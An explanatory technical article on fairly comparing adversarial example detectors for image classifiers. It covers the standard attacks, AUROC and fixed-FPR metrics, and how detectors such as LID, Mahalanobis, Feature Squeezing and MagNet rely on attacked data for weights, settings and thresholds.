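# Comparing adversarial example detectors fairly: supervision, reimplemented baselines and evaluation choices

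## What is an adversarial example detector, and how is one scored?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. It is usually a photograph with faint noise added. People see no difference, but the classifier may label a dog as an aeroplane. An adversarial example detector works alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that the system can reject them instead of acting on the wrong label.

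Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) listed more than thirty detectors in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. They graded the detectors' published accuracy in stars because they thought exact figures would be unfair when the original papers had used different classifiers, datasets and attacks. A paper that runs its own comparison can hold those things fixed, but some detectors will still have learned from attacked inputs while others have seen only clean ones.

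### How large a change counts as slight

Write x for the clean input (an image is a long list of pixel values), δ for the change and x' for the result. Then

x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and the attack succeeds if the classifier labels x correctly and x' wrongly. The bound ε is the perturbation budget. The bars stand for a norm, which turns a whole list of changes into a single size.

Most detector papers measure the size of a change to an input with the L∞ norm, the L2 norm or both. L∞ is the largest change to any one value, and L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Brightening every pixel by 0.02 is a change of 0.02 in L∞ and √(4 × 0.02²) = 0.04 in L2. Brightening only one pixel, by 0.04, gives the same L2 size but doubles the L∞ size to 0.04.

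On real images, the L∞ and L2 sizes of the same change are very different. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving each of them by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Papers also use different pixel scales. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses a scale from 0 to 1, while *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses whole numbers from 0 to 255, so "ε = 8" in one paper can be "ε = 0.031" in another.

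### The attacks that recur in the tables

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM, in some tables FGM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs one step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here L is the classifier's loss, which measures how far its prediction is from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by ε in that direction.

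The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small steps of this kind and clips the image back to within ε of the original after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop from a random point within ε of the original, often with several restarts. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed PGD as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Papers don't always follow these definitions. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob, 2022) describes a PGD attack that starts from the clean image, which would be BIM as defined here.

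Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Its accuracy fell from 89.11% to 14.45% under FGSM, which takes one step, and to 1.9% under BIM and 0.78% under PGD, which take several.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW, in some tables Opt) instead look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, computes the shortest L2 step to the boundary with another class, and repeats until the label flips. CW minimises the size of δ plus a weighted penalty that shrinks as the score of a wrong class overtakes the others. A confidence setting controls how far the wrong class must lead. The Boundary attack needs no gradients, only the labels that the classifier returns to queries. It starts from a heavily altered image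 that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong.

In their standard form all of these target the classifier alone, as an oblivious attacker would; an adaptive attacker also works against the detector.

### From a score to a flag

Almost every detector computes a number for each input and compares it with a threshold. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) write the rule as "flag x when m(x) > τ", where m is the score and τ the threshold. Some papers reverse the scale, as in the experiments of Goibert and colleagues, where a high score means the input is clean.

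The threshold can be set using clean inputs alone. Yun and colleagues sort the scores of n clean inputs from lowest to highest and, for a target false alarm rate α, use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 clean inputs and a target of 5%, that is the 950th lowest score. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below the target on average, but only if future clean inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When they set a 5% threshold with 5,000 clean images, 5.58% of another 5,000 exceeded it.

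Two rates then describe the detector at that threshold:

- True positive rate (TPR) = attacked inputs flagged ÷ all attacked inputs.
- False positive rate (FPR) = clean inputs flagged ÷ all clean inputs.

Attacks can fail, so "all attacked inputs" can mean every input that was attacked or only those where the attack succeeded. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. In its main PGD test, that left 3,066 of 5,000 images.

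### AUROC by hand

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, and AUROC (often just AUC) is the area under the curve.

Suppose a detector gives three clean inputs the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three attacked inputs the scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Flag every score of at least | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
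| 0.4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The curve has height 2/3 over the first third of the FPR axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 2/9 + 3/9 + 3/9 = 8/9, or 89%. Counting pairs is a faster way to get the same number. Of the nine possible pairs of an attacked input and a clean one, the attacked input scores higher in eight. The exception is the pair in which the attacked input scores 0.4 and the clean one scores 0.6. AUROC is therefore the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. A score unrelated to whether an input was attacked has an AUROC of 50%.

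An AUROC far below 50% means that the score separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. If we flip the sign of all six scores, the attacked input has the higher score in only one of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 11%. The separation is unchanged, and flagging low values instead of high ones restores the AUROC to 89%. A coding error can cause this reversal, but so can the attack itself. For example, if a detector treats low classifier confidence as suspicious and an attack drives confidence up, the detector will rank the attacked inputs as cleaner than the clean ones.

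To use a detector's score, someone has to know whether high or low values indicate an attack, and checking this on attacked examples already counts as using them. Yun and colleagues avoid this by normalising two scores on clean data and adding their squares, so that an unusually low value raises suspicion as much as an unusually high one.

### Fixing one of the two rates

AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform differently at the threshold chosen in practice. Suppose one detector scores three clean inputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and three attacked inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A second scores the clean inputs 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and the attacked inputs 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. For both detectors, the attacked input scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs of a clean and an attacked input, which gives an AUROC of 67%. If no false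 alarms are acceptable, the first detector catches no attacks, because one clean input scores higher than all of them, while the second catches two of the three. If every attack must be caught, the first detector is better, because it flags only one of the three clean inputs while the second flags them all.

Papers therefore often report a single point on the curve. "TPR at 5% FPR" is the share of attacks caught at the threshold that flags 5% of clean inputs. "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of clean inputs flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) uses this second measure, which it calls FPR95, for the related problem of detecting inputs unlike the training data.

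The choice of threshold matters in practice. Wan and Yang set the thresholds of eight detectors to give an FPR of 0.1% on clean images, and the detectors caught between 13.8% and 99.97% of successful PGD attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports results for jailbreak detection, where the inputs are prompts written to get past a language model's safeguards. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, TPR rose from 11.4% to 100% as FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

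*Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), on detecting AI-generated images, prefers AUROC to plain accuracy because accuracy depends on how researchers pick the threshold. That is a good reason to distrust accuracy at an unexplained threshold, but it applies less to TPR at a stated FPR, because that measure specifies how the threshold is picked. Some current papers report both AUROC and TPR at a fixed FPR. *Learning to Verify* (2026), for example, reports AUROC and TPR at 5% FPR.

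### What counts as supervision

Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised when the defender uses adversarial examples to design and train it, and unsupervised when the defender uses only clean data. Later papers divide detectors differently. One example is LID (local intrinsic dimensionality), a score computed from an input's distances to its nearest neighbours inside the network. *NeuroTrace* (2026) classes it as supervised, whereas *KoALA* (2025) lists it separately from "detectors trained with adversarial examples".

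Under a strict definition, a detector is supervised if its developers used attacked examples to fit its weights, choose its settings or set its threshold. It is unsupervised only if they used clean inputs alone for all of these steps. Settings include the network layers the detector reads, the number of neighbours it counts and the direction of its score.

This definition changes some familiar labels. Wan and Yang's detector is supervised because they train its scoring parts on 8,000 pairs of clean and PGD-attacked images, even though they calibrate its threshold on clean images. Of the baselines listed with it in the same table, one had 256 such pairs and the others had none, though Wan and Yang also ran a comparison with matched numbers of pairs. Goibert and colleagues present their main results as unsupervised because they fit the final model on clean data. For CIFAR-100, a version of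 CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, they also adapted the parameters to each attack, which is supervision by tuning.

The same detector design can be trained with or without attacked images. *SpaNN* (2025) detects adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers, unlike the faint changes made by the attacks above. It is normally trained on attacked images. In one experiment it was retrained with random inputs in place of the attacks, and its accuracy was generally lower.

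### The comparison at issue

Goibert and colleagues proposed a detector that uses the pattern of activity an input produces across a network's connections. They compared it with LID and with the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from the nearest class average. Aldahdooh and colleagues list both older methods as supervised. In their main comparison, Goibert and colleagues instead fed every detector's features to a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around clean examples and flags whatever falls outside. They reasoned that a defender cannot know the next attack in advance, so results from supervised training give "a false sense of security".

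That is a sensible position about deployment. It also means that the LID in the main comparison is not quite the LID its designers published. Goibert and colleagues ran one test both ways, on photographs of house numbers under a weak PGD attack, and reported AUROC:

| Detector | With attacked examples | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|
| New detector | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| LID | 83.5% | 77.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 77.2% | 71.2% |

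The new detector scores highest in both columns. It leads LID by 9.7 points when all detectors train only on clean data and by 4.9 points when all may use attacked data. The two detectors' 80% confidence intervals are well apart in the first case and overlap slightly in the second. In this test, about half of the 9.7-point lead depends on LID not having the attacked examples it was designed to use.

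## Where do published detectors use attacked examples?

Researchers still compare new detectors with LID and the Mahalanobis detector, both from 2018. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its method with these two. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) compares its method with both and with two newer detectors, and objects that LID and Mahalanobis "still rely on adversarial samples for training".

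Both detectors compute their basic scores from clean images. Their designers use attacked images only afterwards, to decide how much weight each network layer gets and which settings to use. "LID without supervision" can therefore mean several things, depending on which of those decisions someone drops and what they put in its place.

Some supervised detectors have no part that can be trained on clean images alone. Aldahdooh and colleagues also list detectors that consist of a second classifier trained to tell clean images from attacked ones.

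### How LID scores an image

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called the image's features at that layer. Two images are neighbours in a layer if their features there are close together. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image.

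Doubling the radius multiplies a circle's area by 4, or 2², and a ball's volume by 8, or 2³, so the exponent gives the dimension. LID estimates dimension in the same way, from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to score higher than clean ones. They reasoned that clean images lie on a surface with few dimensions inside the space of possible images, while an attack can change every pixel and so push an image off that surface in many directions.

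To estimate the LID of an image x, take the distances r₁ to r_k from x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, and compute

LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k) )⁻¹.

With k = 4 and distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ratios to the largest distance are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their natural logarithms are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0, which average −0.592, so the LID is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. For a second image with distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms average −0.080 and the LID is about 12.5. Its neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, which is typical of a high-dimensional space.

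Multiplying the distances from a point to its neighbours by ten does not change its LID, so LID does not measure how far away the neighbours are. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two points that have the same number of neighbours at the same average distance. The normal point has an LID of 1.53 and the attacked one 4.36.

Up to here LID needs no attacked images, because all the neighbours are clean.

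### How LID becomes a detector

Ma and colleagues trained a detector on these scores in four steps:

1. Keep the test images that the classifier labels correctly, and use 80% of them to train the detector and 20% to test it.
2. Divide the images into minibatches of 100. Make an attacked copy of every image, and a noisy copy with random noise of the same size as the attack's change.
3. At each layer, compute the LID of the clean, attacked and noisy versions, always with the clean minibatch as the neighbours. This gives one number per layer, or 26 numbers per image for the CIFAR-10 network.
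4. Fit a logistic regression, with the attacked images in one group and the clean and noisy images in the other.

A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, here the probability that the image was attacked. The noisy copies are meant to keep the detector from flagging harmless noise.

Attacked images are used mainly to set the weights. For the CW attack on CIFAR-10, the LID scores of attacked images could be distinguished from those of other images only after the network's convolution and pooling layers, and most clearly at the last layer, softmax, which produces the class probabilities. Eighteen of the 26 scores were therefore nearly useless against this attack.

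A plain sum of LID values across layers could miss attacked images. Suppose one layer gives clean images values near 2 and attacked images values near 3, while another layer gives both kinds anything from 10 to 30. In the sum, the variation in the second layer would hide the difference in the first. Rescaling every layer to the same spread on clean images would help, but the useless layer would still count as much as the useful one. The regression can give the useless layer a weight near zero because it is trained on images labelled as clean or attacked.

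Ma and colleagues also used attacked images to choose k. They tried values from 10 to 100 and kept the one with the highest AUROC averaged over all five of their attacks, which was 20 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and 30 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). They report a single k for each dataset, so even when they trained on FGSM alone and tested on other attacks, those other attacks had helped to choose k. This probably matters much less than the weights, since the AUROC changes little with k in their plots.

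The noise also depends on attacked examples, though to a lesser extent, because its size comes from the attack. Someone without attacked images would have to choose the size some other way.

The published results also assume that the defender knows which attack will be used. Ma and colleagues trained and tested on one attack at a time, so their CIFAR-10 AUROCs of 98.9% for CW and 82.4% for FGSM come from detectors with different weights. A deployed system would normally use a single set of weights. The detectors also had plenty of training examples. The CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 84.56% of the 10,000 test images correctly, which left about 6,800 images for training the detector, each with an attacked copy.

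Ma and colleagues openly described their detector as a baseline classifier for showing how well LID separates attacked images from clean ones, and they left robust detection to future work. Later papers have often treated the detector as a finished defence.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They wanted one method to detect both attacks and foreign images, which are ordinary images of a kind the classifier never trained on.

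The score needs only clean training images and their labels. Write f(x) for the features of image x, N for the number of training images and N_c for the number in class c. The detector first computes the average features of each class,

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ f(x_i), summing over the images of class c,

and then one covariance matrix S for all classes together. This matrix records how much each feature varies around its class average and how the features vary together:

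S = (1/N) Σ (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ, summing over all images, where c is the class of x_i.

The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class average, scaled by S and with a minus sign:

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

High values of M indicate a clean image, whereas high values of LID indicate an attacked one. The scaling matters because some features naturally vary more than others. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25 and the class average is (0, 0), an image at (2, 0) has M = −2²/4 = −1. An image at (0, 2) is equally far from the average by ordinary distance, but it has M = −2²/0.25 = −16 because a clean image would rarely be that far from the average in the second feature.

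There is a theoretical reason for sharing one matrix between all classes. If every class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape, the class probabilities follow the same formula as a softmax layer. This suggested to Lee and colleagues that the features of an ordinary softmax classifier might form such clouds. In support, they found that assigning images to the nearest class average, with distance measured using the shared matrix, was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier.

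Some recent descriptions of the baseline end here and omit two further steps in the detector that Lee and colleagues tested against attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) credits Lee and colleagues and describes the detector as bell curves fitted to clean training data, with the smallest distance as the score. *Learning to Verify* uses a "diagonal Mahalanobis" baseline, a name that normally means keeping each feature's variance and ignoring the correlations.

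### Pre-processing and layer weights

The first addition changes the image before scoring it:

x̂ = x + η · sign(∇ₓM(x)).

This is similar to FGSM, but it moves every pixel in the direction that raises the score, so the image looks more normal. The detector then scores x̂ instead of x. Lee and colleagues found that this can separate normal images from foreign ones more clearly. They picked the strength η from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

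The second addition computes a score M_ℓ at the end of each block of layers and adds the scores up with weights:

α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α_L M_L.

The weights come from a logistic regression, as in LID. To detect attacks, Lee and colleagues trained it on attacked, clean and noisy versions of 10% of the test images and kept the other 90% for evaluation. They chose η by cross-validation within that 10%. In their main results, the attacked images in both sets came from the same attack.

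Ma and colleagues found that the last layers worked best for LID against CW, while Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often gave better Mahalanobis scores than the final features, including against DeepFool. These findings don't contradict each other, because the scores, attacks and networks all differ. But they make it hard to replace the learned weights with a fixed rule for choosing layers, because it is hard to tell which layer to use without testing it on attacked images.

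### How much the extra steps can matter

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of both steps using images from another dataset instead of attacks. They trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and had the detector separate CIFAR-10 images from unaltered SVHN images of house numbers. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images and counted how many SVHN images the detector rejected.

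| Pre-processing | Layer weights | House numbers rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| Yes | No | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| No | Yes | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.42% | 99.14% |

Either step alone brings most of the gain. The full detector loses four or five percentage points without one of the steps, and 42 without both. Rerunning only the bare score therefore tests a much weaker detector, at least on this task. The difference in AUROC is smaller, at about five points.

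The 42-point gain does not measure the value of supervision, because pre-processing with a strength fixed in advance would need no foreign images and might keep part of the gain. Detecting house numbers is also a different problem from detecting attacks, because house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, while an attacked image is a normal CIFAR-10 picture with slight changes.

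Another result in the same paper comes closer to isolating the tuning data. For the table above, Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from SVHN, so it had examples of exactly what it would have to reject. They then kept both steps but tuned on FGSM attacks instead. The share of house numbers rejected changed as follows:

| Classifier | Tuned on house numbers | Tuned on FGSM attacks |
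|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 89.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.9% | 41.9% |

DenseNet is another common type of classifier. With the same formulas and task, taking away well-matched tuning examples causes a loss of anywhere from about one point to 50. The size of the loss can therefore depend heavily on the classifier, and a figure from one network is a poor guide to another.

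### Kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) introduced an older baseline, usually KD+BU in tables, that combines two scores.

Kernel density compares an image with the training images of its predicted class, using the features of the last hidden layer. A training image at distance d contributes exp(−d²/σ²), where the bandwidth σ controls how quickly the contribution falls toward zero as d grows. A low total is suspicious. Bayesian uncertainty runs the image through the network 50 times, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and measures how much the predictions vary. A large variation is suspicious.

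Neither score requires attacked images, but the logistic regression that combines them is trained on clean images and on attacked copies made with four different attacks.

A setting such as the kernel density bandwidth, σ, can be supervised in one paper and not in another. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* describes the usual method of picking the σ that best fits the clean training data. When Ma and colleagues ran kernel density as a baseline, they picked σ by its average AUROC over their attacks, as they did with k for LID. This treated the two methods alike but made kernel density more supervised than it had to be. The choice could matter because kernel density was more sensitive to σ than LID was to k.

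One attack also reversed the direction of the uncertainty score. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for 74.7% of images under FGSM and 92.9% under CW, but for only 4.0% under a version of BIM that keeps altering the image long after the label has flipped. Ma and colleagues suggest that such images end up so far inside the wrong class that switching off units barely affects the prediction. A rule that flags high uncertainty would miss nearly all of them. Ma and colleagues trained a regression on this attack that reached an AUROC of 97.3% using uncertainty alone, but a regression trained on FGSM got the direction wrong.

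Learned weights can even hide a mistake in a formula. Lee and colleagues print the LID estimate without its final inversion, and this omission turns high values into low ones. It may be a misprint, since they used Ma and colleagues' code. The error might matter little in a supervised detector, because the regression would reverse the signs of the weights. But a detector trained only on clean data that flagged high values would rank attacked images as the cleanest.

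### Feature Squeezing

Aldahdooh and colleagues class Feature Squeezing and MagNet as unsupervised. Neither trains weights on attacked images, and both can set their thresholds on clean ones. Attacked images still influenced some of the choices about these detectors.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) starts from the idea that a small simplification of an image should not change what the classifier sees in it. The simplification, or squeezer, might reduce the number of colours, replace each pixel with the median of its surroundings, or average similar patches of the image. If g(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities, the score is

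‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences. If squeezing changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The maximum is 2, when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterwards. With several squeezers, the detector takes the highest score.

The threshold is set using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of those in the training half of the data exceed it. On the other half, the false positive rate was 3.98% for MNIST and 4.93% for CIFAR-10, but 8.33% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The ImageNet test used only 900 clean images, so about two dozen images determined the threshold.

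Attacked images entered through the choice of squeezers. The researchers tried several combinations and kept the one with the best detection results across all their attacks, eleven in total. Some of the CIFAR-10 results show how much depends on this choice:

| Squeezer | Threshold from clean images | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Colour reduced to 1 bit | 1.9997 | 1.3% |
| Colour reduced to 5 bits | 0.3301 | 30.9% |
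| Patch averaging, weakest setting | 0.2770 | 48.4% |
| Median of 2 × 2 pixels | 1.1296 | 83.6% |
| Best combination | 1.1402 | 84.5% |

Clean images are enough to rule out the worst squeezer but not to find the best one. Reducing colour to 1 bit has a threshold of almost 2, which means it changes the classifier's answer on many normal images. *Feature Squeezing* treats a lower threshold as better, but six of the other ten single squeezers had a lower threshold than the best one, the 2 × 2 median, and none of them caught more than 55.1% of the attacks. Under the strict definition, the published version is therefore supervised by tuning. In the final step of that tuning, the best combination beat the 2 × 2 median alone by only 0.9 points.

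A short companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), also used attacked examples to set the threshold. It used only the 2 × 2 median and chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a set in which half the images were attacked. On CIFAR-10 this caught 95.3% of the attacked images but also flagged 20.3% of the clean ones. *Feature Squeezing* explains the problem with choosing a threshold this way: most real inputs are harmless, so a detector with high accuracy but many false alarms is of little use in security work.

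A threshold chosen this way affects accuracy, TPR and FPR, but not AUROC. Weights, k and pre-processing strength change the scores, so they can change all four metrics.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (2017) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. After training on clean images alone, it should rebuild clean images well and attacked ones badly. One type of MagNet detector measures the rebuilding error,

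E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖,

where ae(x) is the rebuilt image. Another type compares the classifier's probabilities for x with those for ae(x), which can differ sharply even when the rebuilding error is small. Before making this comparison, it softens the probabilities by dividing the classifier's raw outputs by a number called the temperature. The system flags an image if any of its detectors does. It passes the remaining images to the classifier in rebuilt form, a separate defence that has nothing to do with detection.

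The researchers set a separate threshold for each detector using 5,000 clean images kept out of training. On MNIST, they allowed each of two detectors to flag at most 0.1% of these images, or five. On CIFAR-10, they allowed 0.5% for the detector based on reconstruction error and 1% for each of two probability detectors, so the three together could flag up to 2.5%. The paper says to choose the "highest" threshold that keeps false alarms below the limit, but it must mean the lowest, since raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms.

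The researchers did not train MagNet on any attack. They made some choices by experiment, such as measuring the rebuilding error with both the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and the L2 norm, but they don't explain what they tested these choices on. They also used temperatures of 10 and 40 on CIFAR-10. They show that low temperatures work better against CW attacks with a low confidence setting and high temperatures work better against those with a high setting, but they don't say whether this guided their choice. MagNet still comes closer than the other four published detectors to using clean data throughout.

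*Learning to Verify* also sets its thresholds on clean inputs.

In the table below, "attacked" means the designers made that choice using attacked images, "clean" means they used only clean images, and "fixed" means they decided it in advance.

| Detector | Combining weights | Layer choice | Other settings | Pre-processing strength | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Attacked | All layers, with attacked data setting their weights | k: attacked | None | Not needed for AUROC |
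| Mahalanobis, full | Attacked | End of each block, with attacked data setting their weights | None | Attacked | Not needed for AUROC |
| Mahalanobis, bare score | None | Fixed | None | None | Clean in *Learning to Verify* |
| Kernel density with uncertainty | Attacked | Fixed: last hidden layer for density | Bandwidth: clean by the usual method, attacked in Ma and colleagues' rerun | None | Not needed for AUROC |
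| Feature Squeezing | None: takes the highest score | Fixed: class probabilities | Combination of squeezers: attacked | Number of colours and filter size: attacked | Clean; attacked in the companion note |
| MagNet | None: one flag is enough | Fixed: pixels and class probabilities | Norms and temperatures: basis not stated | None | Clean |

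## What happens when the attack differs from the one a detector was trained on?

The main results for LID and the Mahalanobis detector come from training and testing on the same attack. A defender can rarely count on that match, so both papers also report results for detectors trained on FGSM, the simplest attack, and tested on others. Some detectors performed almost as well as before, while others did far worse than guessing.

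### Training on FGSM alone

Ma and colleagues ran their version on CIFAR-10. They fitted a logistic regression to FGSM images and applied it to test images attacked in four other ways. Two of these were versions of BIM: one stops as soon as the label flips, and the other always takes 50 steps. The third, JSMA, changes the most influential pixels two at a time, and the fourth was CW. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

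| Score | Trained on | BIM, early stop | BIM, 50 steps | JSMA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Same attack | 68.38 | 98.70 | 85.77 | 91.35 |
| Kernel density | FGSM | 69.15 | 89.71 | 85.72 | 91.22 |
| Uncertainty | Same attack | 81.60 | 97.32 | 87.36 | 91.39 |
| Uncertainty | FGSM | 81.67 | 2.65 | 86.79 | 91.27 |
| LID | Same attack | 82.51 | 99.78 | 95.87 | 98.94 |
| LID | FGSM | 82.30 | 91.61 | 89.93 | 93.32 |

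LID still has the highest AUROC in every column, but its lead over the runner-up shrinks on every attack except the 50-step BIM. Against CW, it beats kernel density by 7.6 points when both are trained on CW and by 2.1 points when both are trained on FGSM. So most of LID's advantage against CW came from training on CW examples.

Kernel density and uncertainty mostly lose no AUROC when the attack changes, because each gives the regression only one number per image, while LID gives it 26. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and multiplying a single number by a weight either keeps that order or reverses it. Training on a different attack should therefore change the AUROC only if it flips the sign of the weight.

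Kernel density's nine-point drop on the 50-step BIM doesn't fit this account, because it is too large to be sampling noise and far too small to be a reversal. In this experiment, Ma and colleagues rescaled the attacked test data to fit the training data. If they rescaled the attacked images separately from the clean ones, that could have changed the order.

### Why an AUROC can fall below 3%

Uncertainty scores only 2.65% because it rises under FGSM but falls under the 50-step BIM. A regression trained on FGSM therefore ranks almost every BIM image as less likely to be adversarial than the clean images.

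Reversing the score gives 100 − 2.65 = 97.35%, almost the same as the 97.32% that Ma and colleagues got by training on this attack. The uncertainty score separated the two groups equally well in both cases, and training on BIM examples only determined whether high or low scores were treated as adversarial.

Supervision can therefore make a very large difference while supplying very little information. No fixed direction works for both attacks. Treating high uncertainty as suspicious gives an AUROC of 70.53% on FGSM and 2.65% on the 50-step BIM, while treating low uncertainty as suspicious gives 29.47% and 97.35%.

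Training a detector on the same attack it is tested on doesn't guarantee that it learns the right direction for a score. Ma and colleagues did this with the uncertainty score on MNIST and got AUROCs of 32.37% for FGSM and 25.46% for the 50-step BIM. They don't explain these figures, but a logistic regression can produce them. With a single input, the sign of its weight depends on which group has the higher average, whereas AUROC depends on how each attacked image compares with each clean one. Suppose three clean images score 2, 2 and 2, and three attacked images score 1, 1 and 10. The attacked average is higher, so the regression treats high scores as a sign of an attack. But the attacked image scores higher in only three of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 33%.

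Flipping such a score can show whether a feature carries any information, but it requires choosing the direction using attacked test images, so the result can't be reported as the performance of an unsupervised detector.

### A larger test with the Mahalanobis detector

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on six classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They trained the detectors' weights and tuned their settings on FGSM, then tested on BIM, DeepFool and CW. This was stricter in one respect than the test by Ma and colleagues, who had chosen k for LID using all their attacks.

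They compared LID and the full Mahalanobis detector with a combination of kernel density and predictive uncertainty. Predictive uncertainty here means the classifier's highest class probability, a different measure from the one Ma and colleagues used, which switches units off at random. The table shows some of the most striking AUROCs, in percent:

| Classifier | Test attack | Detector | Trained on the test attack | Trained on FGSM |
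|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | BIM | Kernel density with uncertainty | 96.80 | 3.10 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | BIM | Kernel density with uncertainty | 82.28 | 16.16 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | BIM | LID | 96.89 | 55.82 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | BIM | Mahalanobis | 96.90 | 96.38 |
| ResNet, SVHN | DeepFool | Kernel density with uncertainty | 89.71 | 84.30 |
| ResNet, SVHN | DeepFool | LID | 92.40 | 67.28 |
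| ResNet, SVHN | DeepFool | Mahalanobis | 95.73 | 72.20 |

The scores in the first two rows are again reversed. Flipping them gives 96.90% and 83.84%, slightly more than training on BIM gave. This suggests that the regression learned only the direction of the scores from the BIM examples, and not a better balance between the two numbers this detector combines.

LID's fall to 55.82% has a different cause, since flipping the detector's scores would only lower the AUROC to 44.18%. The cause is probably the weights on the layers. Suppose clean images have LID scores of 2 in an early layer and 5 in a later one. FGSM raises only the early score, to 4, and BIM raises only the later one, to 8. A regression trained on FGSM would put all its weight on the early layer, because the later one doesn't help detect FGSM. BIM images would then get the same total as clean images, and the AUROC would be 50%.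 Lee and colleagues don't report the fitted weights, so this is a guess about the actual detector.

On the same classifier and attack, the Mahalanobis detector loses only half a point. But it loses 23.5 points against DeepFool on SVHN, in the last row of the table, so its performance can depend on training with the right attack. The ranking of the three detectors also changes in that row. Mahalanobis is best and kernel density with uncertainty is worst when all three train on DeepFool, but kernel density with uncertainty is best by 12 points when they train on FGSM.

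Averaging over the six classifiers gives a more balanced picture. The table shows how many points of AUROC each detector lost when it trained on FGSM instead of the attack in the test:

| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | CW | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with uncertainty | 36.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
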